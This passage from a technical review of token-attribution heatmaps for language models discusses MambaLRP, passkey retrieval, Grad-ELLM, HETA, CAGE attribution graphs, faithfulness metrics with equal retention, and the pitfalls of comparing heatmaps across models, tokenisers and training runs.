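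An even spread is also close to what a random choice of tokens would produce. The selection always returns ten tokens, even if the first has most of the relevance and the tenth hardly any. In a text of 8,000 tokens, a little noise can put almost any token in tenth place. The histograms also use a logarithmic scale, on which a bar for ten tokens is a third as high as a bar for 1,000, so the rare long distances look more common than they are. Adding up the relevance at each distance, instead of counting tokens, would better show how much the distant text contributes.

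The difference between Llama-3 and Mamba is even harder to interpret because Llama-3 has about 60 times as many weights and the two models were trained differently. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of model size and training data remain an open question. Isolating the effect of recurrence would require a Mamba model and a Transformer of the same size, trained on the same data.

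The models also wrote different summaries. Llama-3 probably took the names in "Anchored by Hudson's Bay, Walmart" from the text, while a model could write that a mall is "in the heart of the city" without drawing on any particular passage. Mamba's shorter distances may therefore reflect its more generic sentence, though the sentence could be generic because Mamba captured less of the distant text. Forcing both models to write the same summary, as Ding and colleagues did with translation systems, would at least ensure that the heatmaps cover the same output words.

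The attribution rules are not fully matched either. Llama's feed-forward blocks also contain a SiLU and a multiplicative gate. The rules from *XAI for Transformers* correct only attention and normalisation, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues mention no further correction for Llama. If they made none, the Llama maps still contain the surplus and the doubling that MambaLRP removes.

The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that even a very small Mamba model can draw on tokens thousands of positions back. The "1972" example is the best evidence, and changing the earlier dates in the text would show whether the predicted year depends on them. The faithfulness scores do not settle this, because they come from classification tasks with mostly short texts. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also note that Llama-3 can use distant text, so this ability is not exclusive to state space models. All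 three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the comparison may not hold for their successors.

### Finding a hidden passkey

A map's highlights are easier to check when the task has a known answer. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must retrieve one important statement hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a numerical passkey among repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green", placing it at 11 different depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They then had a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, complete the phrase "The passkey is".

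The usual measure, retrieval accuracy, counts how often the model writes the correct number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which checks whether the most relevant tokens in the MambaLRP map are at the passkey's position. They considered the top two tokens because the token just before the generated one usually ranked first and the evidence for the passkey second.

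Retrieval accuracy and explanation-based accuracy can disagree. In one example, the passkey was 6300, which the tokenizer split into "6" and "300", and the text also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model wrote the correct number, but the map for the generated "300" highlighted the "300" in the room number. This is a success under retrieval accuracy but a failure under explanation-based accuracy.

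Rezaei Jafari and colleagues regard this as a right answer based on the wrong evidence, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Once the model has written "6", it can produce "300" by copying whatever followed an earlier "6", which is "300" in both places in the text. The map for the "6" would be more informative, because producing that token required knowing which number was the passkey. Another check would be to change the room number to 6400. If the model still answered 6300, it would not have needed the room number.

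Explanation-based accuracy also depends on the map being faithful. A low value could mean either that the model used the wrong evidence or that the map misidentified the evidence it used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that MambaLRP accurately identified the information the model used to retrieve the passkey. To match the length used in fine-tuning, they stopped at 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the length of the longest HotpotQA texts.

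## Heatmaps for long answers from decoder-only language models

When a model retrieves a hidden passkey, researchers can check the heatmap against the passkey's known location. A free-form answer has no such location, so they usually score its map by corrupting the text and measuring how the output changes. Maps of long answers are also harder to interpret. The map for a 500-token answer has 500 rows, and the prefix for the last row includes 499 tokens that the model generated.

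### Grad-ELLM: gradients at the attention layers

Gradient × input carries the derivative from the target score all the way back to the embeddings. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan propose Grad-ELLM, which takes the derivative at the attention layers instead. For each output token, it works as follows:

1. Run the model and take the output o of an attention layer at the last position. This vector is a weighted sum, o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value vector from position i and λᵢ is its attention weight.
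2. Backpropagate from the logit of the output token to o. The derivative with respect to entry c of this vector is the channel weight w_c.
3. Score each token as Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ_c w_c vᵢ,c).
4. Repeat this for several layers, add up each token's scores and rescale the totals to between 0 and 1.

If Grad-ELLM used the model's real attention weights, step 3 would be gradient × input applied to λᵢvᵢ, the vector that position i adds to the layer's output. Instead, it uses looser weights, made by rescaling the similarity scores that normally go into the softmax so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For three tokens with similarities of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The second token therefore gets half the weight of the first, although the model attended to it far less. Huang and Chan chose this because they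 want the map to include tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to, since these probably carry similar information.

The method adds information about how tokens reach the last position but loses other information. Step 3 discards negative contributions, so the map cannot show which tokens lowered the logit. A value vector in a higher layer may contain information from other tokens, so its score applies to a position rather than to the word there. The derivation also treats the logit as the sum of the attention layers' contributions and leaves out the blocks that transform each position separately.

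Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 0.63 for gradient × input and 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps. These times don't include choosing the number of layers. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the best setting for each model and dataset.

### HETA: second derivatives and masked tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities. The attribution of token i for the next token is

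Attrᵢ = Mᵢ · (β · Sᵢ + γ · Iᵢ)

where β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

Mᵢ is a gate that estimates how much information flows from token i to the last position. It follows the attention weights from layer to layer and accounts for the size of each value vector. The gate values sum to 1 across all tokens.

Sᵢ measures curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target token's log-probability. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, this matrix would have about 4.4 trillion entries. HETA avoids computing the full matrix by multiplying it with a few random vectors, which takes extra backward passes but needs far less memory.

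Iᵢ measures the effect of masking the token as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), between the model's output probabilities p for the full text and q for the text with the token masked. The divergence is 0 if masking changes nothing. If masking changes the probabilities of two candidates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. No part of the score can be negative, so HETA, like the gradient norm, cannot show whether an input token supports the predicted token or counts against it.

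Curvature is often close to zero in the same places as the gradient, which weakens Pramanik and colleagues' argument that second derivatives capture influence there. Their main example is a ReLU unit, which outputs 0 for any negative input, so both derivatives are exactly 0 in that range. On the flat part of the tanh curve, at x = 3, the second derivative is only about −0.02, although setting x to zero would remove the whole output. Masking would reveal this drop, so the masking term solves the problem better than the curvature term. Curvature helps at points such as x = 0 on the curve x², where the slope is zero but the function bends.

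The curvature estimate also leaves out interactions between tokens. HETA applies each random vector to one token's embedding and reads the result for that same embedding, so it ignores the second derivatives linking that token to others. For the product x₁ · x₂, the only non-zero second derivatives are those linking x₁ and x₂, so the estimate for both inputs would be 0.

In Pramanik and colleagues' own tests on four models, all three parts helped, but curvature helped least. They scored how well the maps picked out the words that supported an answer, from 0 to 1. The full method scored 0.81. The score fell to 0.72 without curvature, 0.69 without masking, and 0.64 without the gate.

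HETA's actual running time is hard to establish. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. That is less than half a second per text, even though the masking term alone needs a forward pass for every token. Huang and Chan measured 45.2 seconds per film review for value zeroing, which also disables tokens one at a time, on a slightly larger model. The HETA paper lists the same 455 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens, but 1,230 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens. Using a simplified Hessian and splitting each text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens reduces the latter to 580 seconds, with a slightly worse result in a deletion test (0.55 instead of 0.58).

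### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and their soft versions

A perturbation test can keep only the highest-ranked tokens and measure how close the output stays to the original (sufficiency), or remove them and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness). Xu and Durrett used both approaches on news summaries and found words that were sufficient but not necessary.

Such tests need a cut-off, such as the top 10 per cent of tokens, and use only the ranking. If one method gives the top two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the results are identical. The soft versions instead treat each attribution score sᵢ, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros, while soft comprehensiveness keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ. The result is the average over repeated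 random draws.

Huang and Chan measure the change in the output with the Hellinger distance. It compares the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary before and after the damage, and ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the scores are

Soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

Soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

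Suppose zeroing the whole text moves the output by 0.8. If keeping tokens according to their attributions moves it by 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75. If removing them according to the same attributions moves it by 0.4, soft comprehensiveness is 0.5. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

For classification, Huang and Chan score only the label the model writes. For longer answers, they calculate both scores at every fifth generated token and average them.

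### Holding the retained share equal

The soft scores are flawed because the average attribution determines how much of the text the test keeps, so a method can score better just because its attributions are larger. Huang and Chan demonstrate this on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Map | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
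| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random attributions score higher on soft sufficiency than every established method in the table because they keep at least four times as many words. The comprehensiveness test removes more words when attributions are larger, but this did little to raise the random attributions' score here.

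Their solution is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average reaches a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of these numbers, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 60 per cent of the text on average and the second keeps 42 per cent. With a target of 60 per cent, α is 1 for the first method and ½ for the second. The two sets of scores then become the same, and so do the test results.

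Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent, with 15 random samples each, and report the area under the resulting curve. Scores of exactly 0 limit the method because they stay 0 for any positive α. If a map gives half the tokens a score of 0, no power can raise its average above 50 per cent.

### Results with equal retention

Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification datasets and two that require longer answers. The longer-answer datasets are TellMeWhy, where the model explains why characters in short stories act as they do, and WikiBio, where it continues a biography.

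Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, came second at 0.887 and 0.517. Grad-ELLM's larger lead, on the first model, comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Across the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550 on that model, below value zeroing (0.568) and last-layer attention weights (0.567).

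On the two datasets with longer answers, Grad-ELLM was never the best method, on either model or by either score. For example, its comprehensiveness on TellMeWhy was 0.649 and 0.593 on the two models, compared with 0.756 and 0.632 for the best methods. The evidence for Grad-ELLM is therefore weakest for long answers, where such maps are most needed. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers using the same scores they then used to compare the methods, while most other methods ran with default settings.

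Gradient × input scored slightly better than Grad-ELLM on average sufficiency for both models (0.504 against 0.487, and 0.467 against 0.454). Gradients not multiplied by the embedding scored 0.500 and 0.467, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the multiplication does not consistently help in recent Transformers. Random attributions scored 0.427 and 0.365, and most methods beat them only when the test kept more than half the text. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the maps rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

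They also tested the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Grad-ELLM again had the best average comprehensiveness (0.420), but attention weights alone were almost as good (0.416) and had the best average sufficiency.

Pramanik and colleagues report much larger gains for HETA, but they used soft scores without equal retention. They tested GPT-J, Phi-3 Medium, Llama 3.1 70B and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With GPT-J on LongRA, which tests whether a model can recall a related word across distracting sentences, HETA's soft comprehensiveness was 10.3, while the best of the nine other methods scored 2.05. HETA's soft sufficiency was 2.31, and several other methods had negative scores. By the formula above, soft sufficiency lies between 0 and 1, so these numbers must be on a different scale.

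HETA's lead is much smaller in an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset. It scored 0.60, against 0.59 for GiLOT, another recent method, and 0.52 for integrated gradients. HETA also has an advantage in any test that removes tokens, because its masking term measures what happens when a token is missing.

Another of HETA's results is impossible as reported. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages by placing part of a story before a science text that answers a question. They score a map by subtracting the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words in the science text. Since each map's attributions add up to 1, the score must lie between −1 and 1, but they report scores from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

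Each team ranked its own method first on its main measure, and neither tested the other's. The rankings of older methods also differ between the two papers. On TellMeWhy, ReAGent, which replaces tokens with suggestions from a separate language model, had higher soft sufficiency than integrated gradients with all four of Pramanik and colleagues' models, but lower with both of Huang and Chan's smaller models. The correction for retained text may explain part of this difference, but the models also differ, and Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with fewer steps to save time.

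### When the model reacts to the gaps

Equal retention doesn't address Bastings and Filippova's objection that, because a model wasn't trained on text with gaps, it may react to the gaps themselves.

Soft tests are meant to reduce this problem, but each trial in Huang and Chan's version still sets whole embeddings to zero, and only the choice of tokens is gradual. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the damaged inputs may still differ from natural text.

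Their BoolQ results suggest that the effect can be large. A comprehensiveness score above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing the entire text did. On one model, the comprehensiveness score averaged over all retention targets was 2.398 for Grad-ELLM and 1.888 for random scores. The partly damaged passages may have disrupted the model's output more than having no passage. Or the model may have tended to give the same answer without any text as it did with the full passage, which would make D₀ small and inflate every score.

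Comparing each method with random scores at the same retention removes part of the problem, since both texts then have about the same number of gaps, but it does not account for where the gaps are. Removing a question mark or an instruction might disrupt the model's output more than removing an adjective, even if none of these contains the evidence for the answer.

Huang and Chan also repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so the gaps could not shift the model's attention. The zeroed embeddings remained. Grad-ELLM then no longer scored highest on Llama, where its comprehensiveness was 0.500 and value zeroing's was 0.532, but it still did on Mistral. Replacing tokens with other words, as Stoehr and colleagues did with memorised paragraphs, avoids gaps but introduces new content that can also change the output.

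### Direct and total influence

A row of a heatmap shows only how an output token depends directly on the tokens before it. Any of those tokens that the model wrote also carry information from the prompt.

Suppose a model writes an intermediate step and then an answer. The answer's attribution is 0.2 for the prompt and 0.8 for the written step. The step, in turn, depends wholly on the prompt. The prompt's direct share of the answer is 20 per cent, but its total share is

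0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, or 100 per cent.

Xu and Durrett's news summary shows the difference. The language model could follow "Sadiq" with "Khan" without seeing the article, so the article's direct influence on "Khan" was small. But the model probably wrote "Sadiq" only because the article mentioned him. Their ablation could not measure this indirect influence because it kept the summary written so far unchanged.

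Indirect influence can also change which part of a prompt seems most important. Suppose a maths problem has two sentences, and the model writes one step before its answer.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct share of the step | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Direct share of the answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Total share of the answer | 0.77 | 0.23 | – |

In the answer's own row, the second sentence has three times the weight of the first. Tracing the step back to the prompt raises the first sentence's weight to 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77, more than three times that of the second.

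### How CAGE traces influence through written text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this calculation into a general method called CAGE. Existing methods usually compute a row for each output token of interest, discard the columns for text the model wrote, and add up the rest. CAGE keeps those columns and builds a graph from them:

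1. Use any attribution method to compute a row for every generated token, with a column for each earlier token in the prompt or the answer.
2. Replace negative attributions with 0 and divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1. The result is a table A of direct shares.
3. Multiply the shares along every path from the prompt to the chosen output, and add up the paths.

In matrix form, the last step is

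Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influence, A² the influence through one written token, A³ through two, and so on. The sum comes to an end because no token can influence an earlier one. In practice, Walker and Ewetz group tokens into sentences, which keeps the graph small enough to read.

Step 2 keeps the calculation stable. If each of ten written steps had an unnormalised influence of 3 on the next, influence would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, along the whole chain. Negative values are also a problem, because multiplying two of them gives a positive value, and paths with opposite signs can cancel. In a test with Qwen 3 8B, normalisation improved the deletion score (lower is better) for a perturbation-based map from 0.214 to 0.186. It made almost no difference for a map that multiplied attention by integrated gradients (0.354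 against 0.351). Dropping negative values without normalising the rows gave that map a slightly better score, 0.346. The drawback of step 2 is that the graph omits any evidence against an output.

Multiplying shares is also an approximation. A written token is a discrete choice, so the prompt affects later text through that token only if changing the prompt would make the model write a different one. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of a step from 0.99 to 0.95, the model will usually write the same step and continue the same way, but CAGE still passes on the sentence's full share.

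Walker and Ewetz tested the method on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. They then counted how many of the original sentences received a fair share of the attribution, defined as between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved this coverage by 40 per cent on average and up to 134 per cent.

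Most of the gain came from methods that perturb the text. For a method that replaces one sentence at a time, coverage rose by an average of 90 per cent across the four models. For integrated gradients, the only purely gradient-based method in the comparison, it rose by an average of about 4 per cent and fell slightly on two of the models. CAGE may therefore add little to the coverage of a gradient heatmap.

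The coverage measure assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally. But a model might ignore a sentence that only introduces a character, and a heatmap that accurately showed this would score lower.

CAGE beat the corresponding direct-only map in all 120 comparisons in the deletion tests, which replaced prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The comparisons covered maths problems, a task that required listing facts from the prompt, and questions that required several steps of reasoning. The average improvement was 16 per cent on the maths problems and 11 per cent on the other two tasks. For integrated gradients on the maths problems, one of the two deletion scores improved by 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the model. These tests score text that the model has already written, so they don't show whether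 it would have reached a different answer if it had started again from the damaged prompt.

### Whether the source loses influence

The difference between direct and total influence affects how to interpret some earlier results. Measuring direct influence, Li and colleagues saw the source fade in their autoencoder heatmap, and Voita and colleagues found that the source share fell as a translation progressed. In the autoencoder, the prefix is meant to be a copy of the source, so the decoder can get the same information from either. A falling source share shows that the decoder uses less information directly from the encoder's output, but the words it generates may still depend on the source just as much.

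CAGE cannot show whether the prompt as a whole mattered less over the course of the answer either. Because every row adds up to 1 and every path leads back to the prompt, the prompt's total share is 100 per cent for each output token, even one that the model produced purely from patterns learned in training. Like relevance conservation, the normalisation fixes this total in advance. The graph can still show which parts of the prompt mattered relative to one another.

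It also matters whether the model wrote the prefix from the source. When Voita and colleagues gave their model the beginning of an unrelated translation, the source could not influence the output indirectly through that prefix. The low source share in that experiment is therefore better evidence of weak reliance on the source than the gradual decline in source share over the model's own translations.

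Researchers can measure both direct and total influence by altering the source. To measure direct influence, they keep the answer's prefix fixed and see how the next prediction changes. To measure total influence, they have the model generate the whole answer again from the altered source. If a late word changes only in the second experiment, the source influences it through the earlier words of the answer.

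## When heatmaps from different models can be compared

The maps in the seven cases look alike, but they show different quantities. The table lists the main choices behind each.

| Study | Target score | Reduction to one number | Normalisation | Texts | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, autoencoder | Not specified | Mean absolute derivative | None described | 1 sentence | None |
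| Madsen, word completion | Logit of the correct word | Gradient norm | None described | 1 passage | Test accuracy by number of letters seen |
| Ding and Koehn, language models | A probe's prediction of number or gender | Gradient × input, plain or averaged | Not needed for ranks and correlations | 9,314 prefixes | Grammatical cues, word swaps, student models |
| Voita and colleagues, translation | Logit of the top-ranked token | Sum of propagated relevance | Source and prefix shares add up to 1 | 1,000 sentence pairs per test set | Models trained with corrupted prefixes |
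| Stoehr and colleagues, memorisation | Negative log-likelihood of 50 tokens | Largest absolute gradient in each weight matrix, not per token | None described | 50 paragraphs per group | Token replacement, retraining of selected weights |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Mamba and Llama | Score of each generated token | Relevance, with different rules for each architecture | Ten highest tokens per row | 127 long texts | Perturbation tests on other tasks, hidden passkey |
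| Huang and Chan, long answers | Logit of each generated token | Positive part of an attention-weighted gradient product | Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | Five datasets | Perturbation tests with equal retention |

All seven start from how a single number responds to small changes inside the model. Beyond that, no two rows match, so comparing maps from different studies cannot show which model relies more on distant text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which researchers should report with each heatmap. Using the same method for both models is not enough to make their heatmaps comparable, because one formula can behave differently in two models that make identical predictions.

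### Rescaling and shifting the embeddings

The toy score 2x₁ + x₂ equals 5 at (1, 3). A second model doubles every embedding and halves every weight, so its inputs are u₁ = 2x₁ and u₂ = 2x₂, and its score is u₁ + ½u₂. A third model keeps the original weights, adds 1 to each original input, and subtracts 3 from the score. All three models give the same score for every text.

| | Original | Embeddings doubled, weights halved | Inputs raised by 1, score lowered by 3 |
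|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (1, 3) | (2, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Score | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 |
| Gradients | (2, 1) | (1, ½) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |

Raw gradient norms from two models are not comparable, because they depend on the scale of the embeddings. If we multiply a model's embeddings by c and adjust its weights to compensate, each gradient g becomes g/c. A heatmap that is twice as bright may therefore only reflect embeddings that are half as large. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding e does not change, because (g/c) · (ce) = g · e.

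In real Transformers, the gradients can also change size while the predictions stay practically the same. Ferrando and colleagues explain that each block in current models normalises the vector it reads. Doubling the embeddings and everything the blocks add to them therefore halves the gradients but barely changes the normalised vectors or the predictions.

Dividing each row by its sum removes a scaling factor shared by all tokens, so both sets of gradients in the example give shares of 67 and 33 per cent. The shares still change if the factor differs between tokens. For instance, doubling only the first embedding and halving its weight changes the gradients to (1, 1) and the shares to 50 per cent each.

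Normalising can also hide a real difference between models. The scores 2x₁ + x₂ and 0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 4.95 both equal 5 at (1, 3), and gradient × input gives their two tokens shares of 40 and 60 per cent in each case. But setting both inputs to zero would lower the first score by 5 and the second by only 0.05. Shares show how a model divides its reliance among tokens, so a comparison should also include the total contribution.

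The third model shows the weakness of gradient × input. The gradients don't change, but the contributions change from (2, 3) to (4, 4), so the second token no longer contributes more than the first. This happens because gradient × input measures contributions relative to a baseline of zero, and zero now represents a different input. Using (1, 1) as the baseline, which corresponds to the old zero, restores the original contributions of 2 · (2 − 1) = 2 and 1 · (4 − 1) = 3.

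Models like GPT-2 add a position embedding to each token embedding. Adding a fixed vector v to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves the sums and the predictions unchanged. However, gradient × input changes by g · v, where g is the gradient, if the analyst multiplies by the token embedding alone. Multiplying by the sum of the two embeddings avoids this.

This is consistent with implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function have the same gradients. The three toy models give the same output for every text, but they compute different functions of their embedding vectors. The gradients are taken with respect to those vectors, so they can differ.

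### Logits, log-probabilities and contrastive targets

The choice of target score can also make equal models look different. The log-probability of token w is its logit minus a term that contains all the logits:

log p_w = z_w − log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Differentiating with respect to an input embedding gives

∇log p_w = ∇z_w − Σᵥ pᵥ ∇zᵥ = Σᵥ pᵥ (∇z_w − ∇zᵥ)

The term for v = w is zero, and the probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − p_w. The gradient's length is therefore at most (1 − p_w) times the length of the largest difference between ∇z_w and another token's logit gradient. It shrinks towards zero as p_w approaches 1.

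With only two candidates, w and f, the gradient is exactly (1 − p_w)(∇z_w − ∇z_f). If one model gives w a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.99, the second map is 50 times dimmer, even if both models' logits depend on the input in the same way.

Logits don't shrink like this, but adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two models could therefore make identical predictions even if one of them adds an amount that depends on the first word of the text. The first word would then be bright only in that model's logit map. Training on next-token prediction doesn't remove this difference, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

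A contrastive target avoids both problems. It explains why the model prefers token w to a particular alternative f, and its value is the difference between their logits:

z_w − z_f = log p_w − log p_f

Anything added to both logits cancels in their difference, so a context word that makes both candidates more likely by the same factor gets a score of zero. The gradient of this difference, ∇z_w − ∇z_f, also has no factor that vanishes when the model is certain.

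The derivation above also shows that a log-probability map is a weighted average of contrastive maps. Each one compares w with another token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives that token. If one model's main alternative to "has" is "have" and another's is "was", the first map mostly concerns grammatical number and the second mostly concerns tense. Using the same alternative for both models makes both maps measure the same contrast.

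A contrastive target makes the question precise, but it doesn't make the gradient more faithful. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) give an example from GPT-2 Small in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2 per cent and "have" 0.1 per cent, a ratio of about 22, which matches the logit difference of 3.1 (e^3.1 ≈ 22). The verb has to agree with "report", but neither the contrastive gradient norm nor contrastive gradient × input picked out that word, and the two methods disagreed with each other.

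The paper's own method, ALTI-Logit, did highlight "report". In each layer, it calculates how much the vector at each position adds to the logit difference, then divides that amount among the input tokens mixed into the vector. For example, if one vector adds 10 and half of it comes from "upon", and another adds 4 and a quarter of it comes from "upon", the total for "upon" is 5 + 1 = 6. On sentences with known grammatical evidence, this method and a simpler version without the mixing step consistently agreed with the evidence better than gradients or erasure. This comparison tests whether the explanations are plausible, but not whether they are faithful to the model's computation.

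### Summaries of two maps

Comparing heatmaps over many texts requires a summary of each map or each pair of maps. Suppose four earlier tokens, from farthest to nearest, have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in model A's map, and 0.30, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.15 in model B's.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a region | Add up the shares in it, here those of the two farthest tokens | 0.80 for both |
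| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of token k | 1.65 bits for both |
| Mean distance | Average the distances to the output, weighted by share | 3.25 tokens for A, 2.95 for B |
| Rank correlation | Correlate the two rankings of the tokens | 0.6 |
| Top-k overlap | Count how many of the k highest tokens the maps share, divided by k | 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 |

The same two maps can look identical, similar or completely different depending on which of the five summaries the analyst uses. An analyst who tries all five and reports the most striking result can find a difference between almost any two maps, so it is better to choose the summary before computing the maps.

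Shares and entropy make sense only for non-negative values, since signed contributions can give a token a share above 100 per cent. Adding up positive and negative contributions separately avoids this.

Overlap depends on the length of the text. In a text of n tokens, two random rankings share on average k/n of their top k tokens, which is 20 per cent for the top ten of 50 tokens but 0.2 per cent for the top ten of 5,000. Maximum entropy also rises with length, and dividing the entropy by log₂ n puts texts of different lengths on the same scale.

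Mean distance is very sensitive to an attention sink. If the first of 1,000 tokens receives 10 per cent of the attribution and the rest lies 20 tokens back on average, the mean is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20 = 118 tokens. The first token would barely change the median distance. The problem with rank correlation is that it gives the order of hundreds of unimportant tokens as much weight as the order of the important ones.

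If the relevant tokens are known in advance, heatmaps can also be compared by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant token has the highest attribution, ½ if the highest-ranked relevant token comes second, and so on. Ferrando and colleagues used the average reciprocal rank. They left out the dot product between heatmap and evidence because it favours the gradient norm, whose scores are never negative.

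A low correlation between two models' heatmaps is hard to interpret without knowing how much heatmaps of a single model differ. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Heatmaps from two models that correlate at 0.5 might therefore be at least as similar as heatmaps made by applying two methods to one of those models.

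### Tokenisers that split words differently

One model may tokenize "spending" as a single token and another as "_sp" and "ending". Their maps then have different numbers of rows and columns, and "ten tokens back" refers to different places in the text. Comparing the maps requires common units, usually words. If a token crosses a word boundary, the units have to be larger, so that each boundary between units is also a token boundary in both models.

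With gradient × input, the columns for a word's tokens can be combined by adding their contributions. Gradient norms can be combined in several ways, which give different results. For a word made up of four tokens, each with a gradient norm of 1, the sum is 4, the average is 1 and the square root of the summed squares is 2. The last is the norm of the joint gradient, which measures the largest effect of a small disturbance spread over the whole word. Adding up the norms makes a word look important merely because the tokenizer splits it into many pieces.

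Rows for the tokens of a word can be added into one row for the whole word if the target is log-probability, because log-probabilities add up and logits don't. The log-probability of "spending" is that of "_sp" plus that of "ending" given "_sp", so the gradients of the two terms add up to the word's row. The part of this row that falls on "_sp" isn't attribution to earlier text, since "_sp" is part of the output word. For words of several tokens, a contrastive target is the difference between their total log-probabilities, which equals the logit difference when each word is a single token.

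Comparisons also need a rule for handling start-of-text markers. If only one model uses such a marker and the marker receives a large attribution, it changes every share in that model's map. An analyst can leave these markers out and report how much attribution they received.

### Many texts and several training runs

A single text can show that two models' heatmaps can differ, but not that they typically do. Running both models on the same texts and averaging the per-text differences removes much of the variation between easy and hard passages.

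Using more texts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two particular trained models, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the architecture, since retraining the same architecture from different random starting weights could change the map. Suppose three LSTMs give the distant text average shares of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.46, and three GRUs give it 0.37, 0.39 and 0.44. The averages are 0.43 and 0.40, but the gap between them is smaller than the spread within either group. Comparing only one network of each type could show anything from the LSTM ahead by 0.09 to the GRU ahead by 0.04, however many texts were used.

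Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain why rankings of inputs can change between training runs. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one run may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate run mainly on the second. Rankings that accurately describe each model must then differ. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Most of their evidence comes from tables of data and from SHAP, a method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of present and absent inputs. The same problem seems likely in text, because a name or fact often occurs several times in a passage.

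One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1 per cent. Interchangeable inputs are then tied. Few researchers can train 25 large language models, but they could instead group repeated mentions together when averaging, so that it doesn't matter which mention a model uses. For models that exist in only one trained version, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a comparison can support conclusions about those models but not about their architectures.

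### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests on image classifiers to check whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned.

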